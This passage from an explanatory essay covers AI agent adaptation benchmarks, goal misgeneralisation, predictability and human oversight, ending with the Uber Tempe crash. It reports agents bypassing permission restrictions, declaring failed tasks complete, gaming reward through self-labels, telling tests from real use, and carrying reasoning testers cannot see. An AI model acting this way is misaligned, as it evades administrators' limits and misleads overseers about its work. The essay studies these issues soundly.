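An agent built on a language model usually has no separate part for any of these steps. If an action fails, the error message becomes part of the text the model uses to choose its next action. The model may then recognise the problem, diagnose it and change course, but the basic design doesn't require it to predict an action's result or check it afterwards. However, the agent can try anything it knows about, without the search limits that kept the pogo-stick agent from breaking its tap.

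Singh, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *When Successful Strategies Fail*, tested how well such agents adapt. Their agents work in a terminal, where they type commands to a computer. In one task, an agent has to count the lines containing the words ERROR, WARNING and INFO in some log files. The researchers' software secretly stored the same text in a different encoding, so an ordinary search found nothing. In one attempt, a small model, GPT-5.4-mini, questioned the zero counts, inspected the raw bytes, identified the encoding and got the right answer. In another, the larger GPT-5.5 also questioned the zeros, but it repeated the search and concluded that the words were absent.

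AGNI (Assumption-Guided Novelty Injection) is the software that makes these changes, using GPT-5.5 at every stage. GPT-5.5 first attempts an ordinary task eight times. If at least one attempt succeeds, AGNI looks for assumptions that the attempts relied on but that are not stated in the instructions. It then designs a change to break one of them. The change may affect what the agent sees, which tools it has, what the computer permits, or how the computer responds. The instructions and the marking stay the same.

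AGNI keeps a change only if the known solution now fails, an adapted solution passes, and GPT-5.5 succeeds in at least one of eight new attempts. It also reads those attempts and rejects the change if, in any of them, GPT-5.5 succeeded without adapting or tried to cheat the marking.

This produced 345 pairs of original and changed tasks in three sets. Seven models attempted every task five times, and all seven did worse on the changed tasks in all three sets. The average success rate fell from 84.1 to 53.4 per cent in one set, from 63.6 to 37.6 in another and from 56.2 to 39.8 in the last. These are the results for the first set, with the share of attempts on changed tasks in which the model repeated a method that had already failed:

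| Model | Success on original tasks (%) | Success on changed tasks (%) | Attempts that repeated a failed method (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 97.0 | 74.5 | 9.8 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 94.5 | 61.9 | 15.2 |
| Kimi-2.6 | 92.7 | 74.7 | 18.1 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 89.4 | 74.2 | 17.4 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 78.6 | 29.4 | 27.8 |
| Grok-4.20 | 71.9 | 35.5 | 40.7 |
| Mistral-Large-3 | 64.5 | 23.6 | 28.1 |

Performance on the original tasks did not reliably predict how well an agent adapted. GPT-5.4-mini beat Kimi-2.6 and DeepSeek-V4-Flash on the original tasks but fell well behind both on the changed ones, so testing only under normal conditions would have produced the wrong ranking for changed conditions.

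AGNI selects changes because they break a working method, so the size of the fall does not show how often changes in real offices make agents fail. AGNI also discards any change that GPT-5.5 never overcomes, which probably inflates GPT-5.5's results. The changes were at least relevant to the other models' work, since those models used the altered part of the system in more than 90 per cent of their attempts.

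### Where the agents lose their way

Singh and colleagues repeated the first set with instructions that stated exactly what had changed but gave no advice on how to respond. This recovered an average of 71.7 per cent of the lost success, with individual models ranging from 59.2 to 82.1 per cent. So in most cases the models could handle the new condition once they knew about it. This somewhat weakens Wray and colleagues' case against broad knowledge, because these agents often had the knowledge they needed but failed to find out that it applied.

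This experiment cannot show which step is the hard one, however, because an agent that knows about a change from the start never forms the wrong plan. The researchers therefore had GPT-5.5 label each step of every attempt. GPT-5.5 and Grok-4.20 recognised a problem at similar rates, in 80.6 and 80.0 per cent of attempts. GPT-5.5 diagnosed the cause in 78.5 per cent and successfully revised its method in 77.5 per cent. Grok-4.20 diagnosed the cause in only 55.3 per cent and successfully revised its method in 47.1 per cent. Most of the Grok-4.20 attempts that failed after recognition therefore failed at diagnosis.

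The comparison isn't entirely even, since GPT-5.5 ran at a high reasoning setting and Grok-4.20 in a mode without extended reasoning. More reasoning helped some models. GPT-5.4-mini solved 41.5 per cent of the changed tasks at low effort and 61.9 per cent at high effort. But Kimi-2.6 did best at medium effort, and DeepSeek-V4-Flash solved 74.2 per cent with its reasoning switched off. GPT-5.5 also judged its own attempts, and Singh and colleagues acknowledge that using language models for such work may introduce biases.

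Diagnosing a problem seems to help, even though agents can sometimes get past an obstacle without doing so. When GPT-5.5 revised its method after diagnosing the problem, it completed the task 96 per cent of the time, against 68 per cent when it revised without a diagnosis. For Mistral-Large-3 the figures were 57 and 16 per cent. Some of this difference may arise because problems that are easy to diagnose are also easy to solve.

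The agents often checked their work poorly. Depending on the model, between 11 and 31 per cent of attempts ended immediately after a step that had failed or only partly worked. In one task, GPT-OSS-120B had to create exactly three files but created four because of a repeated heading in the data. It blamed a blank line, tried to delete a file that did not exist, saw that there were still four files, and declared the task complete. In another task, GPT-5.5 built a program and confirmed that the file existed, but never ran the program, which could not start.

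A successful adaptation can be worrying when it bypasses a restriction. One altered computer refused the usual command for starting a server, with the message "Operation not permitted", and the successful agent started the server another way. On another, a setting stopped the computer from finding software packages to install, and the successful agent deleted the setting. Both actions were right because the obstacles were artificial faults. In a company, an administrator might have imposed the same restrictions on purpose, and bypassing them would be evasion. Singh and colleagues recognise that an agent may complete a task through harmful actions or by violating operational constraints, and they recommend evaluating its conduct as well as its results.

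### Can training teach adaptation?

Singh and colleagues also trained two small models, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-14B, by reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and is trained to favour what succeeded. After training on ordinary tasks, Qwen3-8B's score rose from 36.3 to 56.9 per cent on original tasks but only from 7.1 to 11.1 per cent on changed ones.

When half the training tasks were changed versions of the other half, success on new changed tasks rose considerably, to 29.5 per cent, with no loss on the original ones. The researchers then had the model label each command as executing, inspecting, diagnosing, revising or verifying. Training with these labels raised success on changed tasks to 37.9 per cent. The labels restore some of the structure of Goel and colleagues' architecture, but as text the model writes rather than as separate parts.

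Rewarding the steps directly achieved much less. One scheme rewarded the model for trying new fixes after labelling a command as diagnosis or revision. The model then used one of those labels soon after a failure 88.2 per cent of the time, up from 31.5 per cent, but its success on changed tasks fell to 25.1 per cent and its commands failed more than twice as often. The reward depended on the labels and the pattern of commands, not on whether the diagnosis was right. A supervisor relying on the labels would have thought the agent had become more careful.

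These experiments involved one change at a time in fairly short tasks. Singh and colleagues say the results do not show that agents adapt reliably when several things change at once, in very long tasks or in open-ended use. They also lacked the resources to try the training on many models.

### Unfamiliar games and the human baseline

While AGNI alters a familiar kind of job, another test, ARC-AGI-3, puts the agent in a world that is unfamiliar from the start. It consists of 135 small puzzle games, most of them private (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026). The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and has a handful of actions, such as pressing a key or clicking on a cell. The games contain no words, numbers or familiar symbols, and nobody explains the rules or the goal. The player has to infer both, and may end up skilfully pursuing the wrong goal.

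The score depends on how many actions the player needs. For each level that an AI system completes, it is

*S* = (*h* / *a*)²,

where *a* is the number of actions the system took and *h* is roughly the median number among the people who completed that level. A system that takes twice as many actions as the human baseline gets 25 per cent for the level. One that takes five times as many gets 4 per cent, and the Foundation stops it there. Later levels count for more, and a cap limits the credit for beating the baseline. The formula penalises blind trial and error, but it also means that a very low score does not show that a system solved nothing.

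When the Foundation launched the test in March 2026, the best model scored 0.50 per cent. GPT-5.5 scored 0.43 per cent soon afterwards, according to ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*. But the same model overcame about three-quarters of the hidden changes in AGNI's first set.

Part of the difficulty was memory. In July, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reported that its GPT-5.6 model did far better when the software retained its reasoning between moves and condensed long histories. With these settings, the model completed all six levels of a game in which no leading model had got past the first. Other developers made diagnosis an explicit step. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard* lists a system called Retrodict, which must test each proposed rule against everything it has recorded before making another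 move.

By September the leading model had overtaken the human baseline. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports best scores for the model of 99.9 per cent with OpenAI's memory features and 62.7 per cent with the standard software the Foundation uses to compare companies. With the memory features, the model used fewer actions than the median person on 96.0 per cent of levels.

*ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports the newest results, dated 4 December 2026. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100 per cent with its developer's memory features and 70.3 per cent with the standard software. Claude Fable 5.2 had the highest score with the standard software, 81.2 per cent. Gemini 4 Argon scored 97.5 per cent with its developer's features and 49.8 per cent without them.

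The best models can therefore learn a small unfamiliar world in fewer moves than a typical person who succeeds at it. This comparison excludes people who gave up. When the Foundation says humans can solve every game, it means that at least two of the ten people who tried each game finished it. The score also doesn't include computation. GPT-6 Astra's best run cost about $18,800 for 55 games, or about $340 each, while the human testers received about $13 for each game they attempted, plus $5 for each one they completed.

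ARC-AGI-3 also omits much of what makes a case like the bankrupt wholesaler difficult. The player knows that every game is new, so it never has to discover that a familiar world has changed. The game does not advance while the player thinks, and a mistake only wastes moves, so the test provides little evidence about how agents handle survival, irreversible damage or time pressure. ARC Prize itself cautions that the games do not represent the complexity and open-endedness of the real world. AGNI does test for hidden changes, but Singh and colleagues did not include any GPT-6 model, so their results cannot show how well the strongest current agents handle such changes.

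The highest scores came from running GPT-6 Astra with OpenAI's memory features, which is also the arrangement that is hardest to inspect. With the standard software, the model had to carry its knowledge forward in notes that the testers could read, although it wrote many of them in its own algebraic shorthand. With the memory features, it also carried forward reasoning that the testers could not see.

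## Predicting what a capable system will do in a new situation

A high score on unfamiliar games shows that a system can learn how a new environment works, but not what it will use that ability for. The kitchen agent has placed correct orders every night for a year. Its goal may be to give the children a safe lunch, but an agent that tried to match last week's order as closely as possible would have placed the same orders, and so would one that bought the first suitable item on the wholesaler's page. These three agents would buy different things on the night of the bankruptcy.

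The general argument has two premises and a conclusion:

1. A record of good behaviour fits more than one goal.
2. These goals favour the same actions in familiar situations and different actions in some new ones.
3. So good behaviour in familiar situations does not settle what the system will do in a new one.

*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) counts a system's behaviour as consistent with a goal if the system can be viewed as performing that task well. The system need not want anything or contain any representation of the goal. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) defines training as ambiguous between two goals if the same policies are optimal for both in every situation the training includes. Such training may produce a system that pursues the unintended goal in other situations.

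The first premise is almost trivially true. A year of correct lunch orders also fits the goal "order the right food until Sunday, then order the wrong food", but schools don't worry about that possibility. The argument matters only if training actually produces systems with unintended goals.

### The coin at the end of the level

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) gave the first experimental demonstrations of goal misgeneralization. One used CoinRun, a video game in which the player starts at the left of a level, avoids enemies and obstacles, and earns points for reaching a coin. Software generates the levels, so an agent cannot succeed by memorising a few of them. In training, the coin was always at the far right, next to a wall, and the agent learned to reach it reliably. When the researchers moved the coin to random places, the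 agent still avoided the obstacles but generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

Goal misgeneralisation occurs when a system keeps its abilities in a new situation but pursues a goal its makers did not intend. A system that simply loses its abilities usually does less damage. The problem was earlier called an "objective robustness failure", and the current term comes from Shah and colleagues.

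The scoring in CoinRun was correct, since the agent earned points only for the coin. But in training, the agent would also have earned full reward by just going right or by going to the end wall. To separate these two goals, the researchers made the wall permeable. The agent ran straight through it all 114 times it got there, so the part that chooses its actions had learned to go right. The part that estimates future reward had learned a different wrong goal, reaching the wall, since it gave its highest values to positions beside it.

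Langosco and colleagues name two conditions for goal misgeneralisation: training must be varied enough to teach robust skills, and some substitute goal must coincide with the intended one in training but diverge from it later. Most real tasks probably meet both. Whether an agent then learns the substitute depends largely on which goal is easier to learn. *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor* (Trinh and Nguyen, 2024) reports signs that a CoinRun agent's internal state does not represent the coin at all. If so, the agent never learned to pick out the coin, so it could not have weighed the coin against the end of the level and chosen wrongly.

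Shah and colleagues found a failure that nobody had set out to produce. An agent had to visit coloured spheres in the right order, and in training it could follow an expert partner that knew the order. When they replaced the expert with a partner that always took a wrong order, the agent kept following, although it could observe the penalties it was collecting, and it scored far worse than an agent moving at random. But many of their other examples were designed to show this kind of failure, and they acknowledge that such examples provide little evidence of how common it is.

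### Unintended goals in language models

Language models can also pick up the wrong rule from good examples. Shah and colleagues gave Gopher, a model with 280 billion parameters, ten sample dialogues about evaluating expressions such as *x* + *y* − 3. In each, the model first asked for the values of exactly two unknowns, so all ten samples also fitted the rule "ask something, then answer". When the researchers asked for 6 + 2, which has no unknowns, Gopher replied "What's 6?"

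*Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization* (2026) describes a case much like CoinRun. In training, the correct answer to every multiple-choice question was option A, and the model learned to pursue that position instead of the correct answer.

In *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026) deliberately built a starker case. They taught a small model, Gemma 3 1B, to answer as one of two characters. Alice answered questions labelled A and refused those labelled B, while Bob did the reverse. At first the model chose each character about half the time. The researchers then rewarded it for correct answers to A questions only. Its accuracy on those rose from 40 to 63 per cent, while its accuracy on B questions fell from 40 per cent to zero, even though the questions were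 identical apart from the label. The model had kept the ability to answer, but the training had selected Alice, who refuses B questions. The researchers call this an existence proof and do not expect natural failures to look much like it.

*Unintended Misalignment from Agentic Fine-Tuning* (2025) offers more natural evidence. It reports that extra training on harmless coding tasks raised the success rate of Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash on one test of agents by 33 per cent. On a test of harmful coding requests, the same training raised the model's compliance rate by 28 per cent and reduced its refusals by 17 per cent. We would expect this from the argument, because "do what the user asks" and "do what the user asks unless it is harmful" require the same behaviour on harmless tasks, so the training did not favour the second.

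Other changes are harder to explain in this way. *Self-Modeling Interventions can Modulate Emergent Misalignment* (2026) summarises research in which training a language model on one narrow subject, such as insecure computer code, made it misbehave across many others. *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training* (2026) applied the same insecure-code training to copies of a model saved at different points in its original training. Some copies became measurably more misaligned and others slightly safer, so a developer who had tested one copy could have drawn the wrong conclusion about another.

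### Does varied training solve the problem?

If too many goals fit the training, more varied training should rule some of them out. In CoinRun, the agent became much more likely to go for the coin when just 2 per cent of training levels had the coin in a random place. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) found that it also helps to choose training situations in which the agent's regret is high. An agent with the wrong goal does badly, and so has high regret, in situations where that goal and the right one call for different actions. This method therefore tends to select the situations that expose the mistake.

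However, the training has to include such situations. Shah and colleagues point out that many features of the world stay fixed throughout training. They imagine an assistant that learned to arrange a woman's social life before the COVID-19 pandemic, when she usually met friends in restaurants. The goals "book a restaurant" and "book what she prefers" fitted that training equally well. During the pandemic she prefers video calls, but the assistant keeps booking tables and even tries to talk her into going. Its developers could have included a pandemic in the training if they had thought of it, but they could not have included every such change.

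Varied training can sometimes teach a model the intended rule even when a misleading cue remains in the data. *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?* (2026) trained language models on patterns in which particular words always played the same roles, so a model could succeed by learning the words instead of the rule. It then reversed the roles. Models trained on a vocabulary of 100 words failed, while those trained on larger vocabularies succeeded despite the same misleading cue. In CoinRun, however, the levels varied in almost everything except the position of the coin, and the agent still learned the wrong goal. Varied training narrows the set of goals a system might learn, but developers cannot yet tell in advance how much variety, or which kind, will be enough.

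People can also use evidence beyond a system's past behaviour. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained 108 agents to find an object of a certain shape and colour in a maze. Most learned one target and then a second. The researchers then put each agent in mazes with two objects and recorded which it reached first. Nothing in the agents' training governed this choice. By giving each object a single score, the researchers could still predict which of two objects an agent would usually choose in about 90 per cent of the pairs they had held back, compared with about half by guessing.

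The training history explained much of this. For example, agents continued to favour features of their first target even after training on the second. Brown and Young used such regularities to predict an agent's choices from its training alone, with good accuracy. This answers the argument, though so far only for small mazes. The regularities may also not hold in other settings. Shape usually mattered more than colour in these mazes, but when Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to find a yellow line and then offered it a yellow gem or a red line, it usually chose the yellow gem.

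A school that buys a kitchen agent has no such training history to study, and it cannot look up the agent's goal. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) notes that there is no established method for reliably attributing goals to agents, and argues that researchers have to examine a model's internal workings as well as its behaviour.

### Knowing the goal but not the actions

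Someone who knows an agent's goal might still be unable to predict its actions. Arbital's *Vingean uncertainty* explains this with Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov. (Arbital was a website where Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher on the risks of advanced AI, set out many of his ideas.) Anyone who could predict all of Deep Blue's moves could play as well as Deep Blue by making those moves. Its programmers could not play that well, so they could not have predicted all its moves, but they knew that it would try to win. Vingean uncertainty, which is named after the novelist Vernor Vinge, is this combination of less confidence about a capable agent's actions and more confidence about their outcome.

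A spectator can assign the same probabilities to two chess programs' next moves and still expect different results. Suppose the spectator estimates the probability of every move Deep Blue might make, and a second program, RandomBlue, picks its moves at random using those probabilities. The spectator should expect Deep Blue to win and RandomBlue to lose, because a surprising move by Deep Blue probably has an advantage the spectator missed, while one by RandomBlue is probably a blunder.

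Confidence in the outcome depends on knowing what the player is trying to do. If somebody had secretly set Deep Blue to lose as quickly as possible, its skill would make a loss more likely, and a spectator confident of a win would be wrong. Arbital suggests that one can sometimes infer an agent's goal by finding a short description of what its past actions achieved. In CoinRun, though, "it reaches the coin" and "it reaches the end of the level" are both short, and both were true throughout training.

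People can predict some of what a system will do without knowing its goal. Arbital argues that if people found an alien machine with superconducting cables, they could guess that the cables carried electricity efficiently without knowing what the machine was for. Similarly, the school can expect the kitchen agent to try to keep its access to the payment card, since it needs the card to buy anything, but the school can't predict from this what the agent will buy.

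People may also be unable to imagine all of an agent's options. Yudkowsky (2015), in *Cognitive uncontainability*, calls an agent cognitively uncontainable if people cannot imagine all its strategies or make sharp predictions about what it can and cannot do. The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy uses the term more broadly, as another name for the unpredictability of AI. In Yudkowsky's example, for a novice, a strong chess program is uncontainable on the board but containable in the room, because the novice knows it will not reach over and tip the board. An agent with a web browser and a payment card has much less definite limits.

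An agent can be uncontainable without being smarter than people if it searches among options that people tend to overlook. The pogo-stick agent that destroyed every birch tree may be a small example. If an agent is strongly uncontainable, people would not recognise its solution as good even if they saw it beforehand. Yudkowsky says that someone in the 11th century could understand cooling a house with river water, but would not see from a drawing of an air conditioner why it would work, because they would lack the necessary facts.

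Even a goal that people wrote themselves can produce a surprise. Arbital's *Unforeseen maximum* describes designers who give a system a goal, *U*, because the best way they can think of to achieve it, π₁, is also good by their own standards, *V*. But the system considers more options than they did and finds another, π₀, such that

E[*U* | π₀] > E[*U* | π₁], while E[*V* | π₀] ≪ E[*V* | π₁].

A capable system may find a new option that can be expected to do better on the stated goal and far worse on what the designers actually wanted. In Arbital's example, the designers ask for smiles and expect the AI to make people happy, but it could produce many more smiles by turning all available matter into tiny molecular smiley faces.

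In 2009, the AI researcher Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed that an AI should maximise its gains in compressing sensory data, which he thought would lead it to do science and make art. Yudkowsky replied that the AI could gain more by building a device that encrypted long strings of ones and zeros and then revealed the key, because data that had looked random would suddenly become highly compressible.

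A new environment can create such an option. Suppose the school asks the kitchen agent for the cheapest order that supplies enough calories. From the wholesaler, that order is pasta with tomato sauce, which satisfies everybody, but from the liquidator it is a pallet of chocolate bars. Unlike the CoinRun agent, this agent has learned exactly the goal people gave it, but they worded that goal badly.

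The argument is strongest for a system that searches widely and always takes the option with the highest score. Agents built on language models don't necessarily do that, and the text they learned from is full of ordinary ideas about what children should eat. Arbital lists imitating people as one way to reduce the danger, along with limited tasks and less extreme optimisation, but doesn't present any of these as a complete solution.

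### Predicting an agent as one predicts a colleague

People don't need a theory of goals to predict that a school cook would not serve chocolate for lunch. They understand a colleague by imagining what they themselves would do in the colleague's position. Perhaps they can predict a system with humanlike abilities in the same way.

Joe Carlsmith makes a good case for this in *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, which responds to Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that training leaves an AI with a tangle of strange drives that happened to earn high rewards. Carlsmith, who was about to join Anthropic when he wrote the essay, points out that language models learn from a vast amount of human writing, so they acquire concepts such as honesty and helpfulness before later training shapes their behaviour. These concepts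 may come to guide what they do. He also thinks that good behaviour has carried over fairly well to new situations so far. He says that people who treat each strange failure as evidence of an alien mind should also count the many unremarkable successes.

In *Shared Minds*, Tremblay, Marois and colleagues (2026) reviewed 363 articles and concluded that people and AI systems both rely on statistical processing, association and approximation, and that both are prone to bias, distorted memories and decisions they cannot explain. The review usefully corrects the idea that people reason like logicians, but it gives little help with prediction, because two systems can both work by association and still have quite different associations.

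*Human- versus Artificial Intelligence* (Korteling, van de Boer-Visschedijk and colleagues, 2021) warns against using one's own mind as a model for AI. Brains and computers differ in structure, speed and how they share what they learn, so even an AI with general intelligence would probably have different strengths and weaknesses from a person's. People also tend to judge how complex a task is by how hard they find it. For example, they find it much harder to multiply two six-digit numbers than to recognise a friend in a photograph, but computers could do the multiplication easily long before they could reliably recognise faces. Some of the paper's examples of what machines do badly are now out of date, but the warning still applies.

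In a well-known riddle, a surgeon cannot operate on a boy because the boy is the surgeon's son, and the listener is supposed to realise that the surgeon is his mother. Stadelmann, Merkt and Barr (2026), in *The stochastic nature of machine learning and its implications for high-consequence AI*, report a version that states outright that the surgeon is the boy's father. A language model still answered that the surgeon was his mother, and explained that the riddle plays on the assumption that surgeons are men. The mistake looks senseless to someone who has just read the question, but it makes sense once they know that the model had learned from many copies of the original.

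The riddle also suggests that human likeness should be the safest guide to a language model's behaviour where many people have written about similar situations and the usual response is right. Relying on it is riskier when a situation closely resembles a common one but differs in a detail that changes the answer, as with the liquidator's website, which looks like any other online shop. Carlsmith accepts the general point. He thinks it quite plausible that the motivations of today's systems are strange in important ways, and says this would make it harder to predict how they will apply in a given case.

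A sceptic may object that the same argument would count against trusting doctors. A doctor's good record is also consistent with several goals, such as helping patients, pleasing the hospital or avoiding lawsuits, yet hospitals trust doctors in emergencies that nobody has seen before. Korteling and colleagues similarly argue that people trust aeroplanes with almost no idea how they work, because engineers have tested them, and that trust in AI should also rest mainly on measured performance.

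The objection is right that uncertainty about a system's goals is no reason to refuse to use it. But a hospital has more evidence about a doctor than the doctor's record. It also knows a great deal about people in general, including what they need and fear and how they usually behave in a crisis, and this rules out most of the strange goals that would fit the record. Tests of an aeroplane support trust in it under the conditions they cover.

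People are also poor judges of how far an AI system's successes extend. In *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024) collected 19,000 examples of people using a model's right and wrong answers to predict where else it would succeed. When mistakes had serious consequences, more capable models could do worse than less capable ones on the questions people chose to give them, because the models' abilities did not follow the pattern people expected.

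AI is easier to test than any professional. The software firm can put copies of the kitchen agent through thousands of simulated bankruptcies, which it could hardly do with a cook. But those tests are useful only if the agent behaves the same way in a real bankruptcy. Barzdukas and colleagues cite extensive evidence that leading models can tell artificial tests from real use. An agent that can do so could pass every simulation and still act differently on the Sunday night.

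## Human oversight and the conditions it needs

Tests cannot show for certain what the kitchen agent will do on the night of the bankruptcy, so the school may want a person to watch it and step in if it goes wrong. Laws and company policies rely heavily on this safeguard. But a person can help only if they notice the problem, understand it and still have time to act, and a new situation can make all three harder.

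Two arrangements for human oversight are common, and *AI and Human Oversight* (Kandikatla and Radeljić, 2025) illustrates both with clinical trials. A person **in the loop** takes part in the system's decisions, as when an AI system selects patients for a trial and a researcher confirms or rejects each one. A person **on the loop** lets the system work and intervenes when needed, as when an AI system processes reports of minor side effects and staff handle the ones it flags. Kandikatla and Radeljić recommend the first arrangement for medium and high risks and the second for low ones. This is sensible, but somebody has to judge the risk in advance, usually from how the system behaves in familiar conditions, and the risk may be higher in unfamiliar ones. For example, an agent that orders bread may be judged low-risk and later start buying from unknown sellers.

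### Four conditions

Neither arrangement guarantees that the oversight works. Zhu and Cai (2026), in *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems*, warn against treating a takeover button as proof of effective control. Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, explain what else it takes. They assume that the main purpose of oversight is to reduce risk, and argue that a person oversees a system effectively if and only if they have four things:

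- **Causal power.** They can make a real difference to the system or its effects.
- **Epistemic access.** They know enough about the situation, including what the system is doing, what could go wrong and what each intervention would achieve.
- **Self-control.** They can decide on any course of action open to them and carry it out, so they must be alert and free to act.
- **Fitting intentions.** They want to reduce the risk, while giving proper weight to other people's interests.

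How much of each a person needs depends on the job. Sterz and colleagues also treat the first three as the conditions for moral responsibility, which matters when deciding who is to blame.

The definition is close to a truism, since somebody who can prevent a harm, knows how, is alert and wants to will usually prevent it. It still helps identify which condition is missing. Someone with a broken stop button lacks causal power, however alert they are, because they have only what Sterz and colleagues call a "pseudo-option". A racist who oversees university admissions may meet the first three conditions and use them to make the results worse.

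### What European law requires

The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of systems it classes as high-risk. Under the European Commission's *Article 14*, providers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. Overseers must be able to understand what the system can and cannot do, notice anomalies and unexpected performance, interpret the output correctly, and override the system or halt it in a safe state. They must also stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output.

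Sterz and colleagues find their first three conditions in this list but little about intentions, because the law mainly concerns what people do. They also criticise the article for not mentioning the system's inputs. Inputs matter in the school kitchen because a manager who saw only an order for bread rolls would not learn that the product page had left out the allergens.

The article allows for unforeseen events. It would still cover a system after the wholesaler's bankruptcy, because ordering lunch would still be the intended use. But the provider must identify the oversight measures before the system goes on the market, when nobody yet knows what the unforeseen event will be.

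The Act's high-risk rules, including Article 14, were due to start in August 2026 for some systems and August 2027 for others, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them. Article 14 will now apply from 2 December 2027 to the sensitive uses that the Act lists, such as recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules, such as medical devices. Systems already on the market before the relevant date are mostly exempt unless their design changes significantly, although those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. An agent that orders school lunches would probably fall outside both groups, so the school would have to decide how much oversight to arrange.

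### What a new situation does to each condition

Suppose the kitchen manager is awake on the Sunday night and the agent's orders appear on her phone with a "cancel" button. The button has always worked, because the wholesaler accepts cancellations until six in the morning. But the liquidator's sales are final, so the button no longer cancels anything. A change in the world has turned a real option into a pseudo-option. Stopping a system is also safe only when doing nothing is safe, and if she stops the agent before it orders, several hundred children have no lunch.

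A lack of real options may also change how overseers see their own knowledge and causal role. In *Don't blame me* (2026), an experiment about a drone crash, participants without a meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable than those with one and saw a weaker causal link between themselves and the crash.

Epistemic access probably suffers most. The manager's app shows the product, price and quantity because the software firm expected her to check those. It has no field for the seller's bankruptcy, and the agent may not warn her either. But she may also have information that the agent lacks, such as a report about the wholesaler in Friday's paper. Sterz and colleagues mention the hope that people will judge unusual cases better than machines do. This hope seems well founded when the person has information or experience that the system lacks, but much less so when both rely on the same web page.

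Self-control usually fails before the new situation arrives. After a year of correct orders, the manager has little reason to study tonight's order. Sterz and colleagues explain that automation bias is especially likely with a reliable system, because people can then rationally attend to something else. If nothing goes wrong for a while, people may slip into what the psychologists Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey called "learned carelessness". The school came to trust the agent because of its good record, but that record also makes the manager less likely to catch the agent's first serious mistake.

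The manager's intentions can shift too. Sterz and colleagues suggest that people who have to file a report after overriding a system may hold back if they think they couldn't justify the override. The manager can approve the order without a report, and she is most likely to hold back from overriding it in a new situation, where she may have only a hunch and no rule to cite.

### The work left to people

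In *Ironies of Automation*, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge (1983) argued that automating an industrial process may expand the problems with its human operators instead of eliminating them. A designer who thinks operators are unreliable tries to replace them, but still leaves them the tasks the designer cannot work out how to automate. She called the result "an arbitrary collection of tasks" (quoted in Inner Airmanship, 2018), for which the designer may have provided little support.

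The operator then has to monitor the machine and take over when it fails. But skills fade without use, and the machine now does the routine work that kept them fresh. If the operator has to take over, something has probably gone wrong, and the situation may call for unusual actions. Bainbridge concluded that the operator needs to be more skilled than average at that moment, but automation has made them less skilled. Monitoring also takes skill. *The ironies of human factors* (2025) points out that unskilled supervisors would not know what to look for.

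This applies especially to unforeseen environments. Designers automate what falls within the design scope and leave the rest to people, so the overseer has to handle the situations for which nobody has prepared any help.

Bainbridge's argument is weaker when people can keep the relevant skill without doing the automated task. A kitchen manager who still talks to suppliers every week will remember the signs that one is failing, even if she hasn't placed an order herself for a year.

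### The crash in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a car belonging to Uber was driving itself through Tempe, Arizona, with an operator behind the wheel. It struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, 49, who was walking a bicycle across the road, away from any crosswalk. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates serious transport accidents, published its findings in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

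The car detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact but never classified her consistently. Smart Cities Dive reported that the car's software did not account for people crossing outside a crosswalk. *Blind Spot* describes the last moments before the impact in detail.

| Seconds before impact | What the system did |
|---|---|
| 5.6 | Detected Herzberg |
| 5.6 to 1.5 | Changed its label for her several times, between "vehicle", "bicycle" and "other", and lost track of her earlier movement with each change |
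| 1.5 | Treated her as stationary and planned to steer around her |
| 1.2 | Identified a bicycle moving into the car's path, recognised an emergency, and held back from braking for one second |
| 0.2 | Began to slow down gently and sounded a warning to the operator |

Uber's engineers certainly knew that people cross away from crosswalks, but such crossings were still outside the car's design scope.

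Uber had disabled the system's emergency steering and braking because they behaved erratically. This left the operator as the safeguard against anything the software mishandled, the kind of leftover task Bainbridge described. The warning came a fifth of a second before impact, too late for anyone to brake.

However, the operator could have acted without a warning. She had causal power through the steering wheel and brake pedal. The road was dry and lit, and an attentive driver would probably have seen Herzberg in time to avoid her or at least slow down. Fortune (2019) reports that the operator was watching a video on a mobile device. She could have gained epistemic access by looking up, but she was not paying attention to the job and perhaps lacked commitment to it.

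Uber had made the operator's failure to watch the road more likely. Less than five months before the crash, it had cut the safety drivers in each test car from two to one, while other companies, including General Motors' Cruise, kept two. The unit that ran the tests had no separate safety division and no formal safety plan. The NTSB found that the probable cause of the crash was the operator's failure to watch the road because of her phone. The contributing factors it listed included Uber's poor risk assessment, its weak supervision of operators and its lack of measures against their growing complacency.

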